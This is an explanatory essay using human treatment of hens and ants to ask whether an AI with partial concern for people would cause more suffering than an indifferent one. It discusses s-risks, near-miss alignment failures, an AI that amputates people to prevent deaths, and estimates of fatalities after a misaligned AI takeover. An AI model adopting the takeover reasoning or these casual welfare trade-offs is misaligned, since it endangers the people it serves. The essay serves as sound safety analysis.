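# Human treatment of animals as evidence on whether a partly concerned AI would cause more suffering than an indifferent one

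## What the comparison with animals is meant to test

A laying hen exists because a farmer needs her eggs. The farmer buys her, feeds her and decides how much space she gets, and if people gave up eggs, nobody would replace her. The builders who dig up an ant neither need it nor brought it there, and they would pour the same foundations if the soil were empty. Human plans harm both animals, but the harm to the ant is usually over once the digger has passed, while the harm to the hen can last for as long as she lays.

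Several well-known warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) compare people to ants. In a TED talk transcribed by the subtitling site Amara, the writer Sam Harris observes that people don't hate ants, and even step over them on the pavement, but destroy them when a building has to go up where the ants live. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quotes the physicist's answer to a question about "evil" AI. He said the danger is competence rather than malice, and gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. Max Tegmark, also a physicist, gives the same example in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. All three worry that a much more capable AI will have some goal unrelated to people and will destroy them because they are in the way.

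The hen suggests another way for things to go wrong. Suppose the AI's goals do involve people, so that it keeps them around, but give little or no weight to what their lives are like. Some writers on AI risk think that such an AI could cause more suffering than one with no interest in people at all. So the question is whether an agent whose goals involve other beings, but not those beings' welfare, causes more suffering than an indifferent agent. ("Agent" here means anything that chooses actions to serve its goals, whether a person, a company or an AI.)

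Nobody can yet observe an AI with that much power over people, but people have had that much power over animals for thousands of years. According to a remark that the quotation site Quotewise attributes to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the way humans treat less intelligent animals is an imperfect guide to how superintelligent cyborgs might treat humans, but it is the best model that anyone can observe rather than imagine.

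### Alignment, near misses and s-risks

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes alignment as the aim of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. A failed attempt may produce an AI whose goal has no connection with people, as in the stock example of a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. It may also produce an AI whose goal is close to the intended one but still wrong.

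Brian Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, uses the term "near miss" for an attempt that gets alignment mostly correct but slightly wrong, possibly with disastrous results. A low-stakes near miss has already happened at OpenAI. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, researchers there meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The bug could have this effect only because the training already included a measure of what people disliked. Tomasik thinks it plausible that many near-miss AIs would cause much more suffering than a paperclip-making AI, though he does not find the overall comparison obvious.

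"S-risk" is short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale because a spacefaring civilisation might contain so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that allows for 10<sup>25</sup> minds around a single star, and if even a small fraction of them lived in misery, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in recorded history. DiGiovanni divides s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of an agent's pursuit of something else, as with a galaxy of hen farms or a vast workforce of digital minds whose owners do not care how they feel. In agential s-risks somebody intends the suffering, and in natural ones it arises without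 any agent's intervention.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes s-risks as existential risks, meaning threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, but notes that extinction eliminates experience whereas an s-risk fills the future with terrible experience. An AI that killed everyone quickly would cause comparatively little suffering, but this would still be a catastrophe by almost any standard. Showing that another AI would cause more suffering is therefore not enough to show that it would be worse. That conclusion also requires the judgement that some lives are worse than no life.

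Sotala and Gloor support this judgement with a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, a majority of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They concede that these answers are predictions about a condition rather than reports from people living with it, but point out that some people with various adverse conditions choose euthanasia where it is legal. Someone who remains unpersuaded, or who values survival above everything else, can accept every claim about suffering and still prefer the hen's position to the ant's.

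### Four ways a goal can relate to another being

"Partial concern" describes an AI that takes some interest in people without giving their welfare full weight. The phrase is confusing because it combines two separate questions, whether an agent's goals require other beings and how much those beings' welfare counts in the agent's decisions. Four terms help separate them.

*Indifference* means that an agent does not need other beings for its goals and gives their welfare no weight. This is the builder's attitude to the ant. Harris's pedestrian, who steps over ants, is strictly speaking not indifferent, because taking a longer stride requires a tiny effort.

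*Use* means that an agent needs other beings as a means to something else, such as food, labour or information. A farmer uses hens, for example. Use does not require ill will, though a used animal may also be treated cruelly. Sotala and Gloor report West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and that factory farming is widespread because it is the most efficient way to produce meat and other animal foods. If growing meat from cell cultures became more efficient still, the same laziness could end factory farming, because people would no longer need the animals.

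*Valuing a kind* means that an agent wants beings of some type to exist, or to look or act a certain way, whatever their lives are like for them. An example is someone who wants deer to live wild in a forest and would object to feeding starving fawns in a hard winter. DiGiovanni observes that many people value undisturbed nature for its own sake, and suggests that agents like them might spread wildlife to other planets and consider the added suffering worth it. Such agents would not accept digital minds in place of living animals, however few resources those required, because they want the animals themselves, unlike the farmer, who wants only the eggs.

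*Welfare weight* is how much an agent will give up to improve another being's life for that being's sake. A cat owner who pays for the cat's dental surgery gives its welfare some weight, and the largest bill the owner would accept roughly measures how much. A farmer who buys better feed only to make the hens lay more gives their welfare no weight, even if they enjoy the feed.

People can give an animal's welfare some weight whether or not they have a use for the animal. A farmer may give up some profit to make the hens more comfortable, and a passer-by may pay a vet to treat a stray cat that nobody has a use for.

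### A small model

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference between needing a being and weighing its welfare matters. Suppose an agent can keep up to 100 animals, and each gives it 5 units of benefit. Housing an animal takes 3 units in poor conditions, 4 in middling ones and 6 in good ones. The animal's welfare score is −4 in poor conditions, −1 in middling ones and +2 in good ones, where a negative score means a life with more suffering than good in it. Total suffering is the sum of the negative scores, with the minus sign dropped.

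Let *w* be the agent's welfare weight: the amount of its own gain that it would give up to raise one animal's welfare by one unit. Its payoff from each animal is then

5 − cost + *w* × welfare.

For an agent that gets nothing from the animals, the 5 drops out.

| Conditions | Cost | Welfare | Payoff if each animal is worth 5 | Payoff if the animals are worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 | −4 | 2 − 4*w* | −3 − 4*w* |
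| Middling | 4 | −1 | 1 − *w* | −4 − *w* |
| Good | 6 | +2 | −1 + 2*w* | −6 + 2*w* |

When *w* = 0, the agent that needs the animals gets a payoff of 2 from poor conditions, 1 from middling ones and −1 from good ones, so it keeps 100 animals in poor conditions and total suffering is 400. Once *w* passes 1/3, the payoff from middling conditions (1 − *w*) exceeds the payoff from poor ones (2 − 4*w*), so the agent switches to middling conditions and total suffering falls to 100. Once *w* passes 2/3, the payoff from good conditions (−1 + 2*w*) is the highest, so the agent switches again and suffering falls to zero. The best available payoff is positive throughout, so the agent never has a reason to keep fewer than 100 animals.

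These thresholds arise because the agent pays for an improvement when *w* is greater than the improvement's cost divided by the welfare it brings. Moving from poor to middling conditions costs 1 and brings 3 units of welfare, so the threshold is 1/3. Moving from middling to good costs 2 and also brings 3, so the threshold is 2/3.

An agent that gets nothing from the animals keeps none when *w* is between 0 and 1, because every entry in the last column is then negative. Total suffering is therefore zero. The agent would start keeping animals only if *w* rose above 3, and it would then keep them in good conditions and purely for their sake.

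Adding a use therefore raises suffering, from zero to 400 at *w* = 0 and from zero to 100 at *w* = 1/2. The second case is perhaps more instructive, because the agent cares enough about its animals to give up half a unit of its own gain for each unit of theirs, and it still causes 100 units of suffering. An agent with neither a use for the animals nor any concern for them causes none.

By contrast, giving more weight to welfare never increases suffering in this model if the agent already has a use for the animals. It reduces suffering in steps, so raising *w* from 0 to 0.3 changes no animal's life. The harm in the model comes from the use, so it would be a mistake to say simply that partial concern makes things worse.

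The steps depend on there being only three kinds of housing. Suppose the agent can set welfare at any level *x* from −4 upwards, at a cost of 3 + (*x* + 4)²/12 per animal. This matches the table at the two ends (3 for poor conditions, 6 for good ones) and makes the first improvements very cheap. The agent's best choice is then *x* = 6*w* − 4, and total suffering is 400 − 600*w* until it reaches zero at *w* = 2/3. A weight of 0.1, which achieved nothing before, now reduces suffering by 60 units. So a small weight is most likely to be futile where improvements come in large lumps, such as a new building, and much less likely to be where small, cheap improvements are available.

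Substitutes can increase the effect of a small welfare weight further. Suppose the agent choosing among the three kinds of housing could get the same product without animals, for a net gain of 1.5 in place of each animal. With *w* = 0, it keeps animals in poor conditions, which yield 2. Once *w* passes 1/8, poor conditions are worth less than 1.5 to the agent, so it gives up animals altogether and suffering drops from 400 to zero in one step. If the substitute yielded more than 2, even an agent with no welfare weight would switch, which is West's point about cell-cultured meat. The table also applies to an agent that values the kind, if the 5 is read as the value it places on an animal's existence, but no substitute can lead that agent to give up animals.

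A near miss can also give *w* the wrong sign, so that the agent counts an animal's suffering as a gain. With *w* = −1, an agent with no use for animals gets −3 + 4 = 1 from each one in poor conditions, so it will create 100 of them to make them suffer. The error must be large, because with *w* = −1/2 the agent would gain only 2 from each animal's suffering, less than the housing cost of 3. Still, this is the only case in the model where an agent with no use for animals creates suffering ones, and it would create none if it gave welfare no weight.

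### What the model assumes about indifference

In the model, the indifferent agent scores zero on the assumption that indifference creates no suffering beings. The agent keeps no animals, but its other activities may bring suffering beings into existence or hurt beings that already exist. The assumption needs testing because the whole comparison depends on it. If the indifferent agent's other projects produced 26 beings with a welfare of −4, it would score lower than the agent that keeps its animals in middling conditions. With 101 such beings, it would score lower than the agent with a use for animals does anywhere in the table.

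Sotala and Gloor describe two ways this might happen with AI. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligent AI might therefore build worker robots or software assistants that feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. It might also run simulations of people, or of the evolution of life, that were detailed enough to contain conscious minds, and discard them once it had the information it needed.

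Sotala and Gloor list "indifference" among the causes of both outcomes, but they mean only that the AI puts no intrinsic value on avoiding suffering. An AI with this welfare weight of zero can still use the beings that suffer. If it builds suffering workers, it is using them, however little it has to do with humans. We therefore always have to specify to whom an agent is indifferent. The paperclip maker may treat people as the builder treats ants and its own software as the farmer treats hens. Reclassifying the software as a case of use keeps the terms consistent, but a comparison of the total suffering each AI would cause still has to include the software's suffering.

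How much suffering there would be is very uncertain. Sotala and Gloor note that if simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that takes no care to avoid creating such algorithms is likely to create many of them, whereas if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, it may be less common. DiGiovanni adds that nobody knows how hard it is to design working minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, suffering on this scale is unlikely by default. If it takes effort, some agents will not have enough reason to make that effort. This is consistent with the model's rule, under which no improvement justifies any effort when *w* = 0.

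The model can be partly defended, because an AI that had a use for people would presumably want workers and simulations too. If both AIs created the same number of suffering minds in the course of their other projects, the difference between their total amounts of suffering would stay the same. The model therefore needs only the weaker assumption that the indifferent agent's other projects cause no more suffering than those of the agent with a use for people. But this is still an assumption, and it could fail in either direction. An AI that gave some weight to human welfare might extend that concern to digital minds, or it might, as Sotala and Gloor warn, care only about humans and minds sufficiently like them.

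The animal record can test at least part of this, because human projects also kill and injure animals that nobody wanted for anything, and the model's zero is wrong to the extent that those animals suffer. A committee of the US National Research Council, which Sotala and Gloor cite, argued on the existing evidence that people should consider at least all vertebrates capable of feeling pain. That covers the hen but leaves open whether ants can feel pain, which makes the ant an awkward test case.

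## The case that partial concern is worse than indifference

Sotala and Gloor write that "small changes to a recipe for utopia" may lead to much more suffering than a superintelligence with completely different goals would cause. They call this failure "flawed realization", a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's goal gets human values mostly right but contains a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. For example, an AI that tried to fill every planet it could reach with happy people might get one thing wrong and fill them with miserable ones, while an AI that turned the same planets into paperclips would have little reason to make anything like a person.

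Their historical example is the dispute over anaesthesia in childbirth. In Victorian London, some opponents feared that anaesthetics would give women "lascivious" dreams, and thought preventing the dreams mattered more than preventing the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might pick up a value like this one and enforce it everywhere. The results would be terrible, even though its designers had succeeded in giving it a value that people held.

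### Why an almost-right goal could be so bad

Tomasik makes this case at greater length in his near-miss essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He argues that human values are a tiny part of the range of possible values, and that most other goals have nothing to do with people. The closer designers bring an AI's goal to human values, the more likely the AI is to create "lots of creatures closer in design-space to things toward which humans feel sympathy". (Design-space here means the range of ways to build a mind.) The AI's mistakes would then affect beings that can suffer, whereas the mistakes of an AI built to make paperclips would produce defective paperclips.

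Sympathy is a questionable guide to which minds can suffer, though. A very alien mind might suffer without resembling anything people feel sorry for. The paperclip maker may therefore look safer than it is, because we would not recognise its victims.

DiGiovanni describes a second way for an almost-right goal to go wrong. Most possible goals ignore suffering, so an AI that ends up with one by accident is unlikely to want more suffering. But training that almost succeeds makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and a further error can then turn an aversion into a desire, as the bug at OpenAI did on a small scale. An AI that cared about minds in general but had a flawed idea of happiness might even create as many suffering minds as it could.

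### A reversed sign and badly made minds

In SignFlip, the first of Tomasik's two examples, an AI contains *V*, a perfect description of what humanity values. Its makers tell it to maximise *V*, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory and it maximises −*V* instead. It then fills every galaxy within reach with torment, and the more accurately its makers described human values, the worse the result. In the earlier model, this AI would have a negative welfare weight.

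Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would correct errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check one another's work for a missing minus sign. But people do make mistakes like this. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's technical staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

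Tomasik calculates how the possibility of a reversed sign affects the case for giving an AI a goal of preventing suffering. Suppose the worst possible future contains one unit of suffering and the future we should expect by default contains a millionth of a unit. An AI with this goal can at best remove that millionth, but if the sign flips, it creates the whole unit. If the probability of a flip is *p*, expected suffering is therefore *p* with the goal and a millionth without it, so the goal makes matters worse whenever *p* is greater than one in a million.

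The threshold equals the assumed default. If the future would otherwise contain a tenth of the maximum suffering, the goal would do harm on average only if the flip were more likely than one in ten. Since nobody knows either number, the calculation shows only how a tiny risk could outweigh a probable benefit. Tomasik calls it simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who might research such questions, but he is less sure about trying to build it into an AI.

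In his second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik suggests this might happen if the AI saves computing power by leaving out some of the detail of a human brain, which drives the simulated people mad. He expects much less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because this AI is not trying to cause any, but the number of minds could still be enormous.

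More concern for animals could make this second failure worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one person. Many animal advocates would value a cow at more than 1/28 of a person. By their standards, then, a universe of badly made cows would contain more suffering than a universe of badly made humans, and they would have made that outcome more likely by persuading people to care about cows.

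The AI in SignFlip has full-strength concern for welfare, but in reverse. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds is devoted to happiness but cannot tell whether its creatures have any. Both examples support the claim that mistakes about welfare can be disastrous, but because neither AI cares only a little, they give no reason to think that giving a small weight to correctly measured welfare does harm.

The same gap appears in a human case that Reducing Suffering offers as evidence that near misses are not just speculation. Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades Briana to care about animals. Briana decides that nature contains too much misery and campaigns to destroy wild habitats. Anthony is horrified and would rather she had taken up stamp collecting. His advocacy has backfired by his own standards, but if Briana is right about nature, animals suffer less as a result. A closer parallel is the trade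 in captive animals that people buy and release as an act of mercy. This trade would not exist if nobody cared about animals, though Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering overall than it causes.

### How the risk might change with alignment work

If near misses are so dangerous, research that brings AI closer to human values might not always help. Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, in which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. The chance of a near miss is practically zero with no alignment research, because the AI's goal is nowhere near human values, and zero with perfect research, because the AI is fully aligned. The chance peaks somewhere between the two, though nobody knows where, and more research reduces the risk only once the world is past that peak.

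A simple formula produces a curve of this shape. Let *a* be the quality of alignment work, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI's goal ends up close to human values with probability *a*, and a goal that is close still has a serious flaw with probability 1 − *a*. The probability of a near miss is then *a*(1 − *a*), which is zero when *a* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1/4 when *a* is 1/2.

The curve does not show total suffering, as Tomasik points out, because an AI that misses by a wide margin may cause suffering too. Call the amount from a wide miss *R* and the amount from a near miss *N*, and assume for the moment that an aligned AI causes none. A wide miss has probability 1 − *a*, so expected suffering is

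(1 − *a*)*R* + *a*(1 − *a*)*N*.

Under this formula, suffering rises with *a* only while *a* is less than (*N* − *R*)/2*N*. If a near miss is no worse than a wide one, better alignment work reduces suffering from the start. If it is twice as bad, better work increases suffering until *a* reaches 1/4 and reduces it from then on. Even when near misses are vastly worse, the turning point never exceeds 1/2. These numbers depend on the invented formula, but they show that a rise and later fall in suffering is not enough to argue against alignment work. The argument also requires near misses to be worse than wide ones, and the world to be at an early stage, where *a* is still below the turning point.

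Tomasik thinks the danger may be greatest when designers know enough to give an AI goals close to human values but not enough to stay in control of it. Designers who stayed in control should notice that the simulated humans were going mad, and could fix the problem. Work aimed at near misses could also reduce the risk without holding back other work. One proposal, which Sotala and Gloor take from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If the AI lacks the information needed to recognise a fate worse than death, reversing its goal cannot make it seek one.

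### Tomasik's invented estimates

The formula was based on the assumption that a fully aligned AI would cause no suffering. Tomasik does not believe this, and he has put numbers on the suffering he expects from a typical rogue AI, such as a paperclip maker, and from a "human-inspired" AI that people control or that shares their values. He calls the numbers "made-up" and gives them in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number.

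| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and software that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Laboratory experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | – |
| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Wild animals that environmentalists insist on preserving | – | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | – | −3 |
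| Other simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Ways to reduce suffering that nobody has thought of yet | – | +50 |
| **Sum** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Empathy should lead people to design more humane software, but Tomasik still gives the human-inspired AI the worse score for workers, because pursuing varied human values may take more of them. A paperclip needs no further computation once the AI has made it, whereas a simulated happy life needs it continually. He expects empathy to help with experiments, and compares this to present efforts to reduce the pain of laboratory animals. The rogue AI, by contrast, might run huge numbers of painful simulations to settle some question in physics.

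The large entry for valued simulations covers video games with conscious monsters. It also covers suffering that nobody thinks about, such as when a spider eats an insect on the ceiling at a simulated party. He does not expect most such simulations to be horrific, but people might run a great many of them. The entries for enlarging the universe reflect the small chance that an intelligent agent could change physics to make room for more of everything, including suffering.

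The human-inspired AI comes out worse by 18.2 units, or about 9%. Changing one guess, the score for valued simulations, from −100 to −80 would reverse the order. Tomasik also considers a rogue AI whose goal is to eliminate something, such as cancer, and which might favor a smaller universe. He suggests that its physics entry might then be +50, which would change the rogue total from −210 to −60. He writes that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he has left out might outweigh everything else. With that much uncertainty in each entry, a difference of 18 between the totals is no evidence about which AI would be worse.

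The sums also leave out near misses. Tomasik separately discusses simulated humans who go mad but gives no number for them, so the table compares an alien AI with a successfully human one. The table still helps show where he expects the harm to come from. Simulations that people want for their own sake, together with wild and simulated nature, account for 103.2 units of suffering, and these are mostly cases of valuing a kind. Empathy, a welfare weight, reduces the harm from experiments by 20 units. On both points, Tomasik's guesses agree with the earlier model.

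### Keeping people without letting them flourish

The forum essay *Pessimistic Shard Theory* makes a more direct argument about an AI that cares too little. Shard theory holds that training gives an AI many partial values, or shards, which bargain with one another over what it does. If so, these values will probably include some concern for people, and designers will get a partly aligned AI without much effort. The essay warns that such an AI might care enough to keep people around but not enough to let them flourish, and that "most things your agent could do to your humans are bad".

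A reply in the comments gives the example of an AI that prevents anyone from dying and, when it can, makes diamonds and gains power. It works out that cutting off everyone's arms and legs would give it more diamonds and more power. The plan would also reduce deaths, because people without limbs get into fewer fights and cannot jump off bridges. The AI carries out the plan without ever considering whether anyone will be happy.

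This AI values a kind of being, since it wants living people, but gives their welfare no weight. An AI that wanted only diamonds and power would presumably have killed them and used their atoms, ending their suffering. Adding a goal that involves people has made the suffering worse, as the theory predicts. Yet concern for their welfare would have helped, because giving it even a small weight might have led the AI to use anaesthetics.

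The claim that most treatments are bad is weaker. An AI does not pick a treatment at random. If it wants only to stop people from dying, the method that uses the fewest resources might be to keep everyone permanently unconscious. That would be a catastrophe, but no one would suffer. How much people suffer depends on what else the AI wants from them.

The essay's main human example is an adult child who will not let a dying parent go. The child cares, but only to a limited degree, and so sends the parent to a "torturous" hospice and returns to work. Hospices exist largely to relieve pain, so this is an odd description of them. Where a parent does suffer, it is because the child refuses to accept death and is unwilling to spend more time or money, and caring less about the parent's comfort would not help. One reader thought the example showed cowardice more than a failure of values. Another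 complained that the essay's examples, which also include rent ceilings and national borders, have no obvious better alternative, and the author agreed that the examples were terrible.

Other readers doubted the conclusion itself. One thought that most of the harm in the examples came from failing to foresee consequences, and that a more intelligent agent would foresee them better. Another argued that an AI this advanced could eliminate hunger and disease, leaving people with nothing worse than boredom or existential dread. The example of the limb-cutting AI partly answers both objections, because that AI foresees the consequences and does not use its abilities for anyone's comfort. The essay's author also guessed that giving a random human godlike power would lead to an s-risk 40% of the time, or perhaps 5% if the AI acted on what that person would want after ideal reflection. If these guesses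 are roughly right, much of the risk comes from unreflective human values, which a perfectly obedient AI would carry out.

In online discussions in 2026, some people made a political version of the argument. They think many near misses would produce an AI that does exactly what a few powerful people want while everyone else lives in inescapable servitude, an outcome they consider worse than extinction. Critics reply that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do every job better than people. Rulers would then need some other reason to keep servants, such as enjoying their own dominance.

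*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to distrust an AI that is almost aligned. In its model, catastrophe remains possible across a wide class of alignment tests and environments, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. But the catastrophe is a "valueless future", which could also be free of suffering, so the result is not evidence on whether a near miss would be worse than extinction.

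### Factory farms as a precedent

Writers on s-risks often point to factory farming as a sign of what powerful agents might do. DiGiovanni notes that the Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth but also led to the suffering of billions of farm animals. People killed around 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, and DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses farming to argue against the idea that progress makes life better, and calls technology's record negative, at least for animals.

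These writers do not usually offer farming as an example of partial concern. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) groups factory farms and harmful experiments under incidental s-risks, though he says farming is too small in scale to be an s-risk itself. The agents responsible for incidental s-risks are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed. DiGiovanni's other precedent is slavery, which people permitted because they gave its victims no moral consideration. In these accounts, farming is evidence that power is dangerous when concern is missing.

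Here "indifferent" again means only giving no weight to welfare, so the same farm can support two different warnings about AI, and both may be right. Comparing the hen with the ant suggests that people would be worse off if an AI needed them than if it ignored them. How little the farmer cares suggests that an AI with no concern for anyone could be terrible for whatever minds it needs, human or not.

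Neither shows that a farmer who cares slightly about hens treats them worse than one who does not care at all. Baumann's agents who would avoid the suffering if doing so required little enough sacrifice come closest to having a small welfare weight. Their problem is that this weight is too small.

### Suffering minds made by an indifferent AI

The second warning is also an objection to the idea that indifference is safer. An AI that ignored people might still create the suffering workers and simulations that Sotala and Gloor describe. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects a "morally indifferent" AI to create them even if they benefited its goals only slightly. The Center cites evolution as weak evidence, since it is a process with no concern for anyone and it produced vast numbers of suffering wild animals.

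It also argues that suffering could arise in so many ways that the chance of at least one occurring may be fairly high. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. But the chances are not independent, because many of the proposed ways require software to be capable of suffering. If it is not, none of those ways can occur.

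Sotala and Gloor give a reason why an AI's workers might feel bad more often than good. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson hypothesised that negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive emotions encourage it to play and build up skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for fear but little for joy. Sotala and Gloor think such a workforce could suffer vastly more than the members of an advanced human civilisation, who would have an interest in helping one another. So they expect an indifferent AI to be worse than a human future that goes reasonably well, though possibly better than a flawed utopia.

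There are also reasons to expect less suffering from an indifferent AI. Tomasik thinks that robots building factories might feel something like stress or fear if they navigated as animals do. Once a paperclip factory was running, though, most of the work could be simple and repetitive, with no hunger, predators or conflict. He is sympathetic to the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might not be conscious at all, because people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and few tasks would be unfamiliar to it. Human-controlled futures might contain far more novelty and therefore far more conscious minds.

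Simulations for research are harder to dismiss, and Tomasik, using invented numbers, gives them four times the weight of the rogue AI's workers. He doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate the whole planet exactly, so an AI would have to simplify. But it might keep the detail for whatever mattered most to its research, such as living things, which are also the parts that could suffer.

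In the near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two reasons to doubt that near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough of human values to avoid simulating the most extreme agony, such as that of an animal being eaten alive, while a paperclip maker would have no reason to avoid it. A near miss might also distort the human idea of a mind so badly that the AI created far fewer conscious beings than a properly aligned one would. He also says, however, that SignFlip and more realistic failures like it could be devastating enough to make near misses the greater danger, even if such failures were very unlikely. He says he does not know enough to have a firm opinion.

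## The case that a little concern protects the weak

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, takes a more hopeful lesson from the way people treat animals. In online exchanges in 2023, he argued that a very slight concern for weaker beings might be enough to stop an AI from killing everyone, and that nobody had good grounds for being nearly certain that an AI would lack it.

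His main opponent was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) explains why he expects a completely indifferent AI to destroy all life on Earth. Living things contain energy that the AI could use, and they would freeze anyway once it enclosed the Sun to collect its light. People might also build a rival AI if the first one left them alone. Soares answers the objection that people have not killed all the cows by saying that people don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. He adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around.

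Christiano thinks this leaves out that people care a little about whether actual cows get what they themselves want, as well as enjoying the sight of cows in a field. In his view, people kill cows to serve some other goal, such as eating beef, and would not do it for an arbitrarily trivial reason.

He measures this attitude by the share of its resources an agent would spend on giving weak beings what they want. He puts humanity's share at much more than one millionth, though it has to cover every weak being that exists, and cows would get only a small part of it. An agent with this slight kindness would make a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species, but not a large sacrifice.

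The last step is to compare that share with the resources an AI would give up by sparing people. Christiano guesses that killing them could increase a powerful AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of this gain comes from speed. Building up industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so a billionth is $100,000 and a millionth is $100 million. An AI as kind as Christiano believes people to be would therefore be willing to give up a thousand times the highest amount in his range. He points out that people already spend more than a trillionth of their resources on treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

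### What one kind species can show

Christiano understood Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. He estimated that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, devote more than a millionth. He found it strange to be so sure that AI would be a million times less kind.

Even one case can matter, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that kindness appears in only one in a thousand intelligent species and a 1% chance that it appears in half of them. If the one species they can observe is kind, that observation is 500 times more likely under the second view, so the probability of that view rises from 1% to about 83%.

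Christiano argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species itself were unkind. This is his reply to the objection that people ask about kindness only because they happen to have it. The objection would apply to someone who predicted that AI would enjoy art because humans do, since that prediction assumes a human quirk is universal.

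Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that may have made people kind, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict what others will do. He takes the length of the list as evidence that an AI is unlikely to turn out the same way. Christiano argues instead that if ten separate things each made people a little kinder, other minds probably have some features of their own that produce kindness. He adds that AI systems learn from human writing and operate where people expect them to be kind.

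Christiano accepts one argument on the other side. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a disadvantage in that training, enough training would eventually remove it. He thinks arguments like this could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero. That seems about right when the evidence is a single observation, particularly of a species that evolved rather than a machine that people train.

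### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Even on Christiano's account, slight kindness does not make an AI takeover safe. In 2023 he estimated a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs, in which being a few days faster could decide who won. He also thought that weak AIs might kill people to secure their victory, and that some AIs might dislike humans or want the whole Earth for a data centre. He considered pure indifference possible but less likely than any of these.

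Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has revised his estimates several times. All the figures below are conditional on a takeover by misaligned AI.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Christiano | About 50% chance that billions die |
| 2023 | Greenblatt, first estimate | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, and about 33% that everyone does |
| Later edit | Greenblatt | 40% chance that more than half die, and 20% that more than 99% do |
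| September 2025 | Greenblatt | Half of all people die on average, and about 25% chance that everyone does |

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt explains the most recent figures. He thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves a chance of about 70% that the motivation exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for AIs with stronger motivations, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for the takeover itself.

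A small motivation could fail because the AI never gets round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and their organisations are almost always bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work. An impatient AI might also refuse to wait a month, even if the delay would matter little to it in the long run.

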